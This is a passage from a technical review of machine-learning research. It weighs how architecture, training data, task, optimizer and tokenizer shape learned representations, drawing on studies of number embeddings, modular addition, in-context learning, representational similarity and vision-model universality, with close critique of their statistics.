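Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, dispute that there are two algorithms. They grouped neurons in the first layer after attention by the frequency they respond to, then examined the neurons' inputs. In one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks, as in a pizza network, these inputs formed the flat disc expected from adding two points on a circle, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a single procedure for clock and pizza networks, in which each group of neurons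 favours a set of evenly spaced answers and the groups' contributions add up.

The reply makes the two algorithms look more alike than their names suggest, but it doesn't remove the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. For example, the strength of the correct answer depended heavily on a − b in their pizza network and only weakly in their clock network. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by the same group as the reply, offers a way to reconcile the results. In its account, both architectures have pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like interactions in later layers. So whether architecture changed the mechanism depends partly on which layers one examines and what one measures. The same is true of number representations in language models.

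### Two measurements of periodic structure

Fu and colleagues trained language models with about 300 million parameters on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. They used the Llama 3 tokenizer, which has a separate token for each number from 0 to 999. Let e(n) be the embedding of the number n, and let N = 1,000.

Their first measurement is the power of the wave with period T:

P(T) = ‖ (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · e^(−2πi·n/T) ‖²

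A "spike" at period T means that P(T) is clearly larger than the power at neighbouring frequencies.

Their second measurement is a linear probe that tries to predict n mod T, the remainder when n is divided by T, from e(n). For T = 10, the remainder is the last digit. They report Cohen's kappa, here multiplied by 100:

κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

At T = 10, a kappa of 85.4 means that the probe gets the last digit right for 87% of numbers.

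Fu and colleagues relate the measurements by sorting the numbers into T groups by their remainder when divided by T, then averaging the embeddings in each group. They prove that the total power at period T and its harmonics (T/2, T/3 and so on) equals N times the variance between these averages. If the power is zero, all the groups have the same average, and a logistic regression probe, the kind they used, cannot learn to tell the groups apart. They state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. For example, the groups {−2, 1, 1} and {0, 0, 0} have the same average, but a cut-off at 0.5 sorts five of the six values correctly.

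A spike is therefore necessary for their probe to succeed, but it isn't sufficient, because it doesn't measure how widely the numbers in each group are scattered around their average. In a small version of Fu and colleagues' counterexample, each embedding is a single value, odd numbers get an extra 5, and the values also rise by a fixed amount from one even–odd pair to the next.

| Drift per pair | Values for 0, 2, 4, 6 | Values for 1, 3, 5, 7 | Power at period 2 | Sorted correctly by the best cut-off |
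|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 | 50 | 8 of 8 |
| 6 | 0, 6, 12, 18 | 5, 11, 17, 23 | 50 | 5 of 8 |

The averages of the even and odd numbers are 5 apart in both rows, so the power at period 2 is the same. With the larger drift, the power at the nearest other frequency is only 21, so there is still a spike at period 2. But even and odd numbers now alternate along the line, so no single cut-off can separate them. When 1,000 numbers alternate this way with ten possible last digits, the best linear classifier is right 10.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

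Fu and colleagues conclude that researchers can't infer from a spectrum alone that a model has learned remainders. They count the 2024 study, which some of them worked on, among those that made this inference. But that study also found that removing the waves lowered accuracy, which is stronger evidence than a spectrum.

### Which property of the text matters?

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained system they examined, including transformers, Mamba models and older word embeddings that involve no language model. They also found these spikes in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

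They then trained the same transformer under ten conditions, using the Muon optimizer each time. The table gives kappa for the last digit.

| Condition | What changes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 85.4 |
| Up to 8 numbers together | Attention can't cross between segments with at most 8 numbers each | 77.2 |
| 64-token windows | The model sees only 64 tokens at a time instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
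| Up to 2 numbers together | As above, with at most 2 numbers | 53.0 |
| 8-token windows | As above, with 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| 4-token windows | As above, with 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| One number at a time | No number can influence the processing of another | 45.0 |
| 2-token windows | The model sees only pairs of neighbouring tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped | Sequences of numbers from other documents replace the originals | 28.8 |
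| Numbers resampled | A random draw replaces each number, with overall frequencies preserved | about 0 |

The spikes were almost the same in all ten conditions. Resampling preserves only how often each number occurs, so frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes. The experiment doesn't show that the frequencies are necessary, because every condition roughly preserved them. Training on text in which all numbers are equally common would test whether they are.

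The probe's score depends on more than frequencies. Swapping the numbers keeps their sequences realistic but breaks their connection with the surrounding words, and this lowered the score by 56.6 points. Preventing numbers from influencing each other lowered it by 40.4. If these losses were additive, removing both sources of information would give a score of −11.6. Resampling removes both and gives a score near zero, so the two sources may partly overlap. However, the scale has a floor at chance, which could make the combined loss smaller than the sum even if the sources didn't overlap.

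Only swapping and resampling alter the text, so calling every condition a change to the data is a little misleading. The other seven conditions leave every token in place and restrict what the model can attend to, which could equally count as a change to the architecture. Separating the numbers also shortens the context the model can use, so these conditions confound the two effects.

What the models learned also depended on the divisor. In the original condition, kappa was 96.1 for even versus odd, 63.5 for division by 5 and 34.9 for division by 4, but near zero for division by 3, 7 and 9. Not all language models have this limit, since the same kind of probe reached 84.4 for division by 7 and 92.0 for division by 9 in DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

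### Why did the LSTM fail?

Fu and colleagues next kept the original text and changed the architecture. Besides the transformer, they trained two linear recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and a 12-layer LSTM. All four models had the spikes, and the LSTM's were more prominent than the transformer's. The linear recurrent networks did almost as well as the transformer on the probe, but the LSTM stayed near chance for every remainder.

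The reason is the scatter within groups. One can find the direction in embedding space that maximizes the ratio of variance between groups to variance within them. For last digits, this ratio was about a hundred times smaller in the LSTM than in the transformer, even though the LSTM had more power at period 10. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the number counts, so Fu and colleagues suggest that its embeddings capture little about numbers beyond how often they occur.

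An LSTM differs from a transformer in many ways, and this one also had fewer parameters (232 million against 320 million) and, unlike the other models, used dropout. Fu and colleagues therefore changed the LSTM in two ways. Reducing it from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised kappa from chance to 85 for even versus odd and to 39 for the last digit.

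The second test is the most informative comparison of architectures in the study because it changes only one component of the network. It shows that neither the LSTM's size nor its recurrence prevents it from learning remainders. Residual connections can't explain the whole gap, since the transformer trained with the same optimizer reached 72.1 for the last digit. They make deep networks easier to train, so the LSTM with residual connections may have done better only because it became a better language model.

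The study can't show whether the effect of the data depends on the architecture, because Fu and colleagues changed the data only for the transformer trained with Muon. Their project page, *Convergent Evolution*, describes the method as varying "one factor at a time". Some interaction is almost certain if the LSTM is included, because swapping numbers lowered the transformer's score by 56.6 points but could hardly lower the original LSTM's, which was already at chance. It is unknown whether the effect differs among the architectures that succeeded. Mamba-2, for example, might rely more on neighbouring numbers and less on the surrounding words than the transformer does. Training Mamba-2 and the repaired LSTM on the swapped and resampled text, with several seeds each, would help test this.

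### Does the optimizer matter?

In the fully crossed part of the study, Fu and colleagues trained each of three architectures on the original text with both Muon and AdamW, a standard optimizer, which gives six cells. The table shows kappa for the last digit in each cell, and the averages and differences come from those six values.

| | Muon | AdamW | Average | Muon's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
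| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 | 78.8 | 13.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 8.1 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.4 | −3.4 |
| Average | 80.0 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 6.0 |

The main effect of the optimizer is 6.0 points in Muon's favour, but this average doesn't describe any of the three architectures well. Muon's advantage is 7.3 points above the average in the transformer and 9.4 below it in Mamba-2. The interaction between optimizer and architecture accounts for 46% of the variation between the six cells, the optimizer for 34% and the architecture for 20%. Architecture's share is small because the table leaves out the LSTM, which Fu and colleagues trained only with AdamW.

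In the Muon runs, AdamW still updated the embeddings, at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. Muon updated only the other weight matrices, at a learning rate ten times higher. Because the probe reads the embeddings, Muon could have affected kappa only indirectly, through the rest of the network.

To tell whether the interaction is real, we need to know how much kappa varies between training runs of the same model. Fu and colleagues average each result over 30 runs, from three random seeds with ten-fold cross-validation for each. In each fold, they train the probe on nine tenths of the numbers and test it on the remaining tenth. They don't state, in the main text or the appendix, that the three seeds are separate training runs of the language model. The Hugging Face collection *Convergent Evolution (Data)* has ten items, the same number as there are data conditions. There could be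 unreleased runs, but most likely the team trained each model once and used the seeds only for the probes.

If so, the 30 runs measure one set of weights precisely but provide no information about variation between training runs. With only one model per cell, the interaction also can't be separated from noise. One could treat the whole interaction as noise and test the main effect of the optimizer against it, but this gives an F of 1.5, and significance at the 5% level requires an F above 18.5.

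The optimizer's effect differs by 16.7 points between the transformer and Mamba-2. That figure combines four training runs, so its standard error is twice the standard deviation between seeds. The difference would stand out clearly only if kappa's standard deviation between seeds were no more than a little over 4 points. The reversal in Mamba-2 is more sensitive to seed variation. A change of scale couldn't remove it, but it is only 3.4 points, so the standard deviation would have to be less than about 1.2 points for it to be convincing.

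Seed variation would have to be enormous to explain the larger effects, such as the gap between the LSTM and the transformer or the loss of 56.6 points from swapping numbers. Fu and colleagues' summary that separable groups emerge only when "data, architecture, and optimizer align" is therefore well supported for the data and the architecture. It overstates the role of the optimizer, since all three architectures in the table scored about 70 or more with either optimizer.

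### When the tokenizer decides

Fu and colleagues also trained the transformer from random weights on addition alone, with two training seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, so the tokenizer split longer ones into groups of three. In the other, every number and every sum was below 1,000 and took a single token.

With nine-digit numbers, both optimizers produced clear spikes in the spectrum, and kappa was nearly perfect for division by 2, 5 and 10. With three-digit numbers, the spectrum varied from run to run and kappa stayed near chance. Under AdamW, the model trained from one seed suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, while the model trained from the other seed never did.

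Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether a sum fits in one token. To compute 457,812 + 264,393, the model has to add the last groups, 812 and 393. Their sum is 1,205, so it must write 205 and carry 1. Each output token is thus a sum modulo 1,000, and because the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, training pushes those embeddings to encode remainders. When the sum of two short numbers fits in one token, the model doesn't need to compute a remainder.

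In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found no short waves in models trained from scratch on addition with single-token numbers. Pretraining on text was necessary in that setting, but models trained on multi-token addition develop short waves without any text.

The nine-digit and three-digit experiments differ in more than tokenization, however. There are only about 500,000 different three-digit problems, and each appeared roughly a thousand times in training, which makes memorising them easier. A second experiment addresses this by using six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One splits numbers into groups of three digits, and the other gives most numbers their own token. Only the model with the first tokenizer developed the spikes and the separable groups. Because the task was the same for both, this is much better evidence that the tokenizer has an effect. However, the second tokenizer also needs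 far more number tokens, and each appears less often in training.

The periods depend on the numeral system. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the probes worked perfectly for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 10, they worked for 2, 5 and 10, and in base 16 they stayed at chance. The proposed explanation is the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how some remainders can be built from simpler ones. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5 must end in 3. This works for 10 = 2 × 5 and 15 = 3 × 5, but 16 is a power of 2, so it can't be split into smaller factors that share no divisor except 1. Base-16 addition also wraps around, so wrapping around can't be sufficient by itself. Three bases are few for testing this rule. Base 12, which splits into 3 × 4, and base 9, which can't be split this way, would test it further.

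## When models are trained for the purpose, does the data or the task matter more?

Fu and colleagues changed the text their transformer learned from but kept the training task the same in those experiments. Comparing the effects of data and task requires varying both. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, measuring how much more alike two networks become when they share training examples and when they share a task. They compared whole representations, so their results don't directly show how data or task affects particular circuits.

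### Shared examples and shared labels

The networks were image classifiers, autoencoders (which compress an input and then reconstruct it) and small language models. Li and colleagues used ten seeds for the image experiments and six for the text experiments.

Two networks overlap in data to the extent that they learn from the same examples, and in task to the extent that they learn to make the same distinctions. Experimenters can control the data overlap by splitting up the examples, giving some to both networks and others to only one. They can control the task overlap by splitting up the labels.

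For the second kind of split, Li and colleagues used ColorShapeDigit800K, a collection of images that each combine a shape, a digit and a colour. Any of the three can serve as the label, so one network can learn to recognise shapes and another digits from the same pictures, which is hard to arrange with ordinary photographs.

The latest version of the study, retitled *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2026), makes a more cautious claim. Vu, Li and colleagues now write that both kinds of overlap are "positively associated" with similarity in many of their settings. The evidence is clear for classifying images and text, and weaker for generating language. The new version also includes diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. The "consequences" concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make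 a network fail. These transfer more easily between vision models that are more alike.

### Does anything else change with the overlap?

The relabelling experiment changes the number of classes along with the task overlap. At the lowest overlap, one network sorts the images into 8 classes and the other into 10. At the highest, both sort them into 800, one for every combination of the three attributes (8 × 10 × 10). The researchers set the overlap themselves, so if nothing else had changed, they could have called it a cause instead of writing "positively associated".

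A network with 8 classes can ignore two of the three attributes, while a network with 800 needs all three. The two networks at the top of the scale could be alike because they share a task, or because each has a demanding task that can be solved in fewer ways.

Some evidence suggests that the second explanation matters. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on geometric facts about 5,075 real cities. The training data contained no coordinates, only city numbers and answers, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4879. There were seven tasks, including distances, angles and the areas of triangles, and Park used three seeds per condition. Networks trained on one task each often had quite different representations. Networks trained on two tasks each were much more alike, even if the two networks had no task in common. Their average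 CKA, the similarity measure from the section on seeds, was about 0.85 in the later layers, where adding a third task made little difference.

So networks can become more similar because each has more to learn, even if their tasks overlap no more than before. Park's tasks all concerned the same map, and image classifiers may behave differently. Still, I expect some of the apparent effect of task overlap in the relabelling experiment to come from the number of classes.

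Park's experiment also shows that the distinction between data and task can be partly a matter of description. All the networks had the same objective, predicting the next character. Park changed what they had to compute by changing the text, so one could call the factor either "task" or "training data". Most experiments on language models have this ambiguity. It is easier to avoid in image classification, where the labels can change while the pictures stay the same.

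The similarity measure may also bias the results towards the task. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that when the test images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether two networks are both good at the task. The most similar networks it compared were those with the lowest capacity, presumably because they couldn't represent anything beyond the categories. Restricting the test images to dog breeds removed this shared signal and revealed differences between the networks within that category. The choice of test images also matters for released vision models, where *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) links the training objective to how far similarities carry over from one dataset to another.

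### What mutual information can and can't compare

To put data and task on one scale, Li and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If X is the amount of overlap and S the similarity, it is

I(X; S) = H(S) − H(S | X)

where H(S) is the uncertainty about S and H(S | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. It is zero if overlap and similarity are unrelated. The estimates in their comparison range from 0.360 to 0.747.

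Higher mutual information doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect. Suppose pairs of networks always have a similarity of 0.80 when their data doesn't overlap and 0.81 when it does. If half the pairs overlap, the mutual information is ln 2, or about 0.69, because the overlap predicts the similarity perfectly. It would still be 0.69 if the similarities were 0.2 and 0.9. With five equally common levels of overlap, each giving its own similarity, it would be ln 5, or about 1.61, so a researcher could more than double the figure for data just by testing more levels of overlap.

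The data and task comparisons also use partly different datasets, and some images or texts may leave more room for networks to differ than others. Some of the difference between the comparisons' values could therefore come from the datasets. I don't think we can tell from these numbers which factor matters more.

### A crossed version

ColorShapeDigit800K would allow a cleaner test. Two of its three attributes must have ten values each, since there are 800 combinations and the third has eight. Call these two attributes A and B. Every network in the following design has ten classes to learn:

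| | Same images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Both networks learn A from one set | Both learn A, each from its own set |
| Different tasks | One learns A and the other B, from one set | One learns A and the other B, each from its own set |

The experimenter would repeat the design with A and B swapped, in case one attribute is easier. The results would show the separate effects of sharing a task and sharing images, and whether shared images matter more when the task is also shared.

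The training sets should be the same size in every cell. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, found that more data and less noise affect the similarity between networks in much the same way. If networks in the low-overlap condition got fewer examples, a difference in similarity could therefore come from sample size instead of overlap. It would also be best to train two new networks for every pair, because if ten networks were reused to form 45 pairs, one odd training run would affect nine of them.

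A further experiment could study the number of classes separately by adding it as a third factor, but the images would need more attributes. With four attributes of ten values each, for example, one network could learn the 100 combinations of the first two while its partner learns the 100 combinations of the other two. Both tasks would be demanding and they would not overlap, which is the condition missing from the relabelling experiment.

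### Changing the label and the architecture

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) had already kept the number of classes constant. They crossed two image-recognition architectures, AlexNet and ResNet-50, with the attribute that the network learned to recognise. Each image showed one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours. Each network learned to tell apart seven shapes, seven textures or seven colours, and the attributes were uncorrelated in the training images. They then used probes to read all three attributes from the upper layers of both the trained networks and untrained ones.

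The task had a similar effect in both architectures. Training made the target attribute easier to read than in the untrained network, unless the probe was already perfect there. It made the other two attributes harder to read, though they stayed above chance. A network trained on shapes probably represented colour better before training, so a successful colour probe is no evidence that training taught it colour.

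Architecture had more influence on the starting point. A second set of images showed large letters made of small letters. In an untrained AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time. In an untrained ResNet-50, the figure was about 25%, and chance was 4.3%. A score of 50% after training would therefore be a loss for AlexNet and a gain for ResNet-50.

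Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which two attributes each predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was still much easier to read than shape, and shape much easier than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks. The harder attribute in a pair was sometimes even harder to read than before training. Because both attributes were equally predictive, how easy each was to read before training seems to have determined the order afterwards. With only three attributes, though, the two orders could match for some other reason.

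The five runs in each condition used different splits of the data but the same starting weights. The error bars therefore show how much the results depend on which shapes, textures or colours the researchers held out. They don't measure variation between seeds, so another set of starting weights might have given a different answer.

Park later varied the seed and found that even networks trained on the same task differed substantially, although differences between tasks were still clear. For example, training on distances gave representations unlike those from the other tasks. Park also found that tasks interacted strongly. Networks could not learn to judge whether two line segments cross when trained on that task alone, but they could when it was paired with any of the other six. If Park had only tested tasks one at a time, the architecture would have seemed unable to learn this one.

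However, adding a task does not always change a network's representations much. In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained networks to report both an easy feature and a hard one. These networks' representations were very similar to those of networks trained only on the easy feature.

### When the data and the architecture both have to be right

In-context learning is the ability to learn a new concept from a few examples in the input, without any change to the weights. It became prominent with large transformers, so the architecture was an obvious explanation. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the training data were also responsible.

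The networks learned from handwritten characters in 1,623 classes. Each training sequence contained eight labelled images, then a ninth whose label the network had to predict. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorise the labels and ignore the examples. In some sequences, called "bursty", the final character had already appeared three times among the eight examples, so the network could also copy its label from them. A second character appeared three times too, so copying the most common label would not work.

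To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues showed the trained network two characters absent from its training data, labeled them 0 and 1 at random, and asked for the label of another example of one of them. Labels memorized during training don't help with this task, and guessing is right half the time.

Transformers learned in context only if the training data had enough bursty sequences and enough classes. With 90% of sequences bursty, in-context learning improved as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again at 12,800, which Chan and colleagues reached by rotating and mirroring the characters. It also improved when a character could have several labels, or when its drawings varied more. These changes made memorising harder, and the networks that learned best in context were usually the worst at remembering labels. One network could do both well only when some characters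 were much more common than others, roughly as words are in natural language.

Chan and colleagues then trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, with the same number of parameters and on the same data, but none learned in context. They tried many hyperparameter settings with one run each, so bad luck with a single setting is unlikely to explain the failure. Data and architecture therefore interacted, since changing the data made a large difference to the transformers and none to the recurrent networks.

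LSTMs can learn in context on some data. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers and LSTMs on synthetic documents, each generated from a hidden concept that the network had to infer in order to predict the text, and both architectures learned in context. The two studies also tested in-context learning differently, so data may not be the only reason they disagree. Still, a researcher who had used only one of these datasets would have reported that architecture was decisive or that it hardly mattered, depending on the dataset.

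*The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* (2024) reproduced the effects of the data in a minimal network that contains only attention. Chan and colleagues had used a 12-layer transformer, which makes it much harder to see which parts produce these effects. The small network's results suggest that the effects of burstiness and the number of classes don't depend on the rest of the transformer, such as its feed-forward blocks.

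### Tracing a mechanism to its training samples

Chan and colleagues had to guess which properties of the data might matter and then build datasets with those properties. In January 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced Mechanistic Data Attribution, which starts from a mechanism in a language model and searches ordinary training text for the samples that strengthened it. Deleting or duplicating those samples changed when induction heads formed, as the first section described.

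The search uses influence functions, which estimate what would happen if a training sample counted slightly more. For a sample z and a head with weights θ, the score is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the sample, and its gradient determines how training on z would change the weights. H contains the second derivatives of the training loss, and multiplying by its inverse adjusts that change for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The function f measures how well the head performs. For an induction head, Chen and colleagues fed the model repeated blocks of random tokens and measured how much the head raised the score of the correct next token. A positive I(z) means that giving z more weight should improve the head.

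This is an approximation, and computing it for the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they applied it only to the period in which the heads normally form. The retraining turns the estimates into causal evidence. To delete the chosen samples, they blocked them from changing the weights.

Several further tests narrow down what the samples do:

- Samples chosen for one induction head had about ten times as much influence on other induction heads as on heads of other kinds. They support the mechanism in general, not one particular head.
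- Influential samples from earlier or later in training worked about as well as those from the period when the heads formed. The sudden appearance of the heads therefore doesn't seem to require a sudden change in the text.
- Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential samples and write programs that generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text raised induction scores by 10% to 16% in four sizes of Pythia, which suggests that structure matters more than content.

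The generated text came from patterns found in the smallest model, which has 14 million parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, these patterns produced a larger rise (10%) than patterns found in that model itself (3%). This suggests that searching a small model may be enough, but it is a single comparison.

The interventions also changed in-context learning, which Chen and colleagues measured by how much better the model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. In-context learning improved when induction heads formed sooner and got worse when they formed later. This fits the idea that induction heads support in-context learning, though the same samples might also have trained other components that help with it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders are possible.

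Deleting samples and varying whole datasets have complementary weaknesses. A deletion experiment can find a cause that nobody had thought of, in natural text, while keeping almost everything else the same. But the change it makes is small. The top 10% of samples accounted for at most half of the total positive influence, so at least half remained after they were deleted. The heads eventually reached their usual strength, but this doesn't show that they would form without repetitive text. They also continued to develop when Chen and colleagues blocked 95% of the samples in a window during their formation, but those samples were chosen at random, so the remaining text still contained its usual share of repetition.

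Training models on a dataset built without the property would test whether the property is necessary. One could use Mechanistic Data Attribution to identify repetition as a candidate, then train transformers and recurrent networks on text with no repetition, the normal amount, and twice as much, using several seeds for each combination. Chen and colleagues studied only transformers, so their results don't show whether the data's effect depends on architecture.

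### Why the comparison has no general answer

Both kinds of evidence suggest that repetition within a text is an important cause of in-context learning, but they differ on how important. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, burstiness determined whether transformers learned in context at all. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the most repetitive samples only delayed the formation of induction heads. The experiments differ in many ways, including how much they changed the repetition. Data may appear to determine whether models learn in context when repetition is varied from none to plenty, but to affect only the timing when a tenth of the samples are removed.

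Comparing the effects of data and task is also difficult because 0% overlap means something different for each. If a researcher randomly splits one collection of images between two networks, their data overlap is 0%, but both networks still learn from the same kind of image, so their data are nearly equivalent. If one network learns shapes and the other learns colours, their task overlap is also 0%, but they need different information. Going from 0% to 100% overlap is therefore a small change for data and a large one for task, so the task will usually appear to matter more. Data could appear to matter more if one network learned from photographs and the other from line drawings, with the same labels.

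The experiments do show that data and task can each matter while the other stays the same. Changing only the labels altered what image classifiers represented, and changing only the mix of sequences determined whether transformers learned in context. As with the variance shares discussed earlier, a ranking of the two holds only for the changes that someone compared. Another laboratory can check whether task matters more than data only if the claim specifies which tasks and which data, as in "sharing labels raised similarity more than sharing half the images."

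## What can be learned from released models that cannot be retrained?

Few laboratories can afford to train a large model even once, let alone in every combination of architecture, data and task. They can instead compare released models that differ in only one attribute. Epidemiologists studying smoking do something similar. They can't assign people to smoke, so they compare smokers with non-smokers of the same age and income, and have to consider what else might differ between the groups.

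The most thorough comparisons of this kind use vision models, which come in hundreds of designs and have more varied training objectives than language models. Supervised models learn to predict the labels people have given to images. Self-supervised models learn from unlabelled images, for example by recognising that two altered images came from the same original. Image–text models learn to match images with their captions.

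### Attributes that go together

Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 released vision models, and their list shows the main difficulty. The table gives the number of convolutional networks (C), which scan an image with small filters, and transformers (T) for each combination of objective and training data.

| | ImageNet-1k (1,000 categories) | ImageNet-21k (21,000 categories) | 142 to 700 million images | Billions of images with captions |
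|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 13 C, 6 T | 11 T | – | – |
| Self-supervised | 9 C, 7 T | – | 4 T | – |
| Image–text | – | – | 2 C, 5 T | 7 T |

Half of the twelve cells are empty. No image–text model was trained on either version of ImageNet, and only image–text models were trained on billions of images. A summary table in the same paper puts two of the ImageNet-21k models under ImageNet-1k, which doesn't change this pattern. Size also varies with the other attributes, since all ten models with more than 400 million parameters are transformers and seven of them are image–text models.

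Suppose the image–text models shared some feature that the supervised models lacked. The objective could be responsible, but so could the training images, and we can't tell which from these 64 models. A regression on all four attributes might still return an estimate for each, but only by assuming that their effects are additive, which means guessing the results in the empty cells. The invented LSTM experiment showed how wrong such a guess can be.

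Researchers can do better by looking for smaller groups of models within the collection that are alike in everything except one attribute.

### How universal is a dimension?

In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) took this approach with 162 vision models. They first needed a way to compare networks whose neurons don't correspond to one another.

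1. Show a model 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, and record the activations in its second-to-last layer.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair of images as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between their activation vectors and σ is a scale chosen for each model. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart.
3. Give each image 50 numbers, none of them negative. Choose them so that multiplying the corresponding numbers of two images and adding up the products comes as close as possible to the images' similarity. Each of the 50 positions is a "dimension". One dimension might have high values for pictures of animals and values near zero for everything else.
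4. Pair these dimensions one to one with the 50 dimensions of another model, so that the total agreement is as high as possible. The agreement s between two dimensions is the squared cosine of the angle between their lists of 22,248 values.
5. Shuffle the images in the other model and repeat the pairing 1,000 times. Let a be the agreement that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. Replace s with (s − a)/(1 − a), or with 0 if the result is negative.
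6. Average the result over the other 161 models. This is the dimension's universality.

The shuffling is necessary because the values are never negative, so even unrelated dimensions overlap somewhat. For example, if shuffled images gave an agreement of 0.2, an agreement of 0.5 on the unshuffled images would count as only 0.375. The revised version of *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* describes the shuffling in detail.

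The 8,100 dimensions had scores from almost 0 to 0.54. Volunteers looked at the images with the highest values on each dimension in a sample. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the highly universal dimensions grouped images by what they showed, such as animals or food.

### Five matched comparisons

To test whether a model's design affects its universality, Mahner and colleagues averaged the scores of each model's 50 dimensions and compared groups of otherwise similar models. In the table, ω² is the share of variation a factor accounts for, and Hedges' g is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations.

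| What differs | Models | Effect size | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Type of task | 23 networks with one architecture, trained on the same images | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Self-supervised method | 10 networks with one architecture, trained on ImageNet | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Use of captions | 9 vision transformers trained on the same dataset | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
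| Size of dataset | 12 models trained on ImageNet-1k or ImageNet-21k | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

The architecture comparison included 34 convolutional networks, 21 transformers, 6 MLP-Mixers (which use plain feed-forward layers to combine parts of an image) and 3 hybrids. The F statistic was 2.54 with 3 and 60 degrees of freedom, and the 95% confidence interval for ω² ran from −0.02 to 0.29.

The task comparison used Taskonomy, a collection of networks that learned different visual tasks from the same photographs. Tasks such as recognising objects or scenes produced the most universal dimensions. Tasks about three-dimensional structure came next, then geometric tasks, and finally two-dimensional ones such as removing noise.

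Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, and that it is probably a general property of learning to see.

### When a test finds nothing

The conclusion relies heavily on results that were not statistically significant, which can mean either that a factor has no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps to tell these apart. For architecture, it is compatible with both no effect and an effect that accounts for 29% of the variation.

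The correction for multiple tests makes effects harder to detect. Mahner and colleagues multiplied each p-value by five for their five comparisons, so the uncorrected value for architecture is about 0.066. To be significant after the correction, architecture would have had to account for about 13% of the variation in the sample. For captions, with only nine models in three groups, the threshold was about 69%. The non-significant result for captions is therefore almost uninformative, especially since captions accounted for an estimated 38% of the variation.

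Researchers need a different test to show that an effect is absent. They have to decide beforehand how large an effect they would count as negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 10% of the variation, the interval for architecture would fail the test, because its upper end is almost three times that high.

The broad categories also make an effect of architecture harder to see, because large differences within a group can hide a difference between groups. The convolutional group includes AlexNet, from 2012, and the much more modern ConvNeXt. Mahner and colleagues' list also puts GMLP-S16 and GMixer-24 in this group, although both are closer to the MLP-Mixers.

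The objective clearly mattered among the Taskonomy networks, where the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation. Mahner and colleagues give this result less weight because all these networks had low universality, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, against a median of 0.22 for the full collection. But individual tasks differed by up to 0.125, which is more than half that median.

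Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the narrowness of the tasks, but the training images could also be responsible, since Taskonomy's photographs show the insides of buildings. Even the networks that learned to recognise objects and scenes averaged no more than 0.12.

### Does the training data matter?

The comparison of ImageNet-1k with ImageNet-21k found almost no difference, but with only six models in each group. A rough 95% interval for g runs from −1.3 to 1.0, so a difference of nearly one standard deviation in either direction remains possible. Mahner and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which treats the groups as unrelated, even though they contained matching architecture families. Comparing each model with its partner would probably have given a more precise estimate.

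They also examined seven image–text models that had the same architecture and objective but were trained on different collections of web images. Universality varied less among these seven than among seven models drawn at random from all 162 (p = 0.009). They took this as evidence that the choice of data makes little difference.

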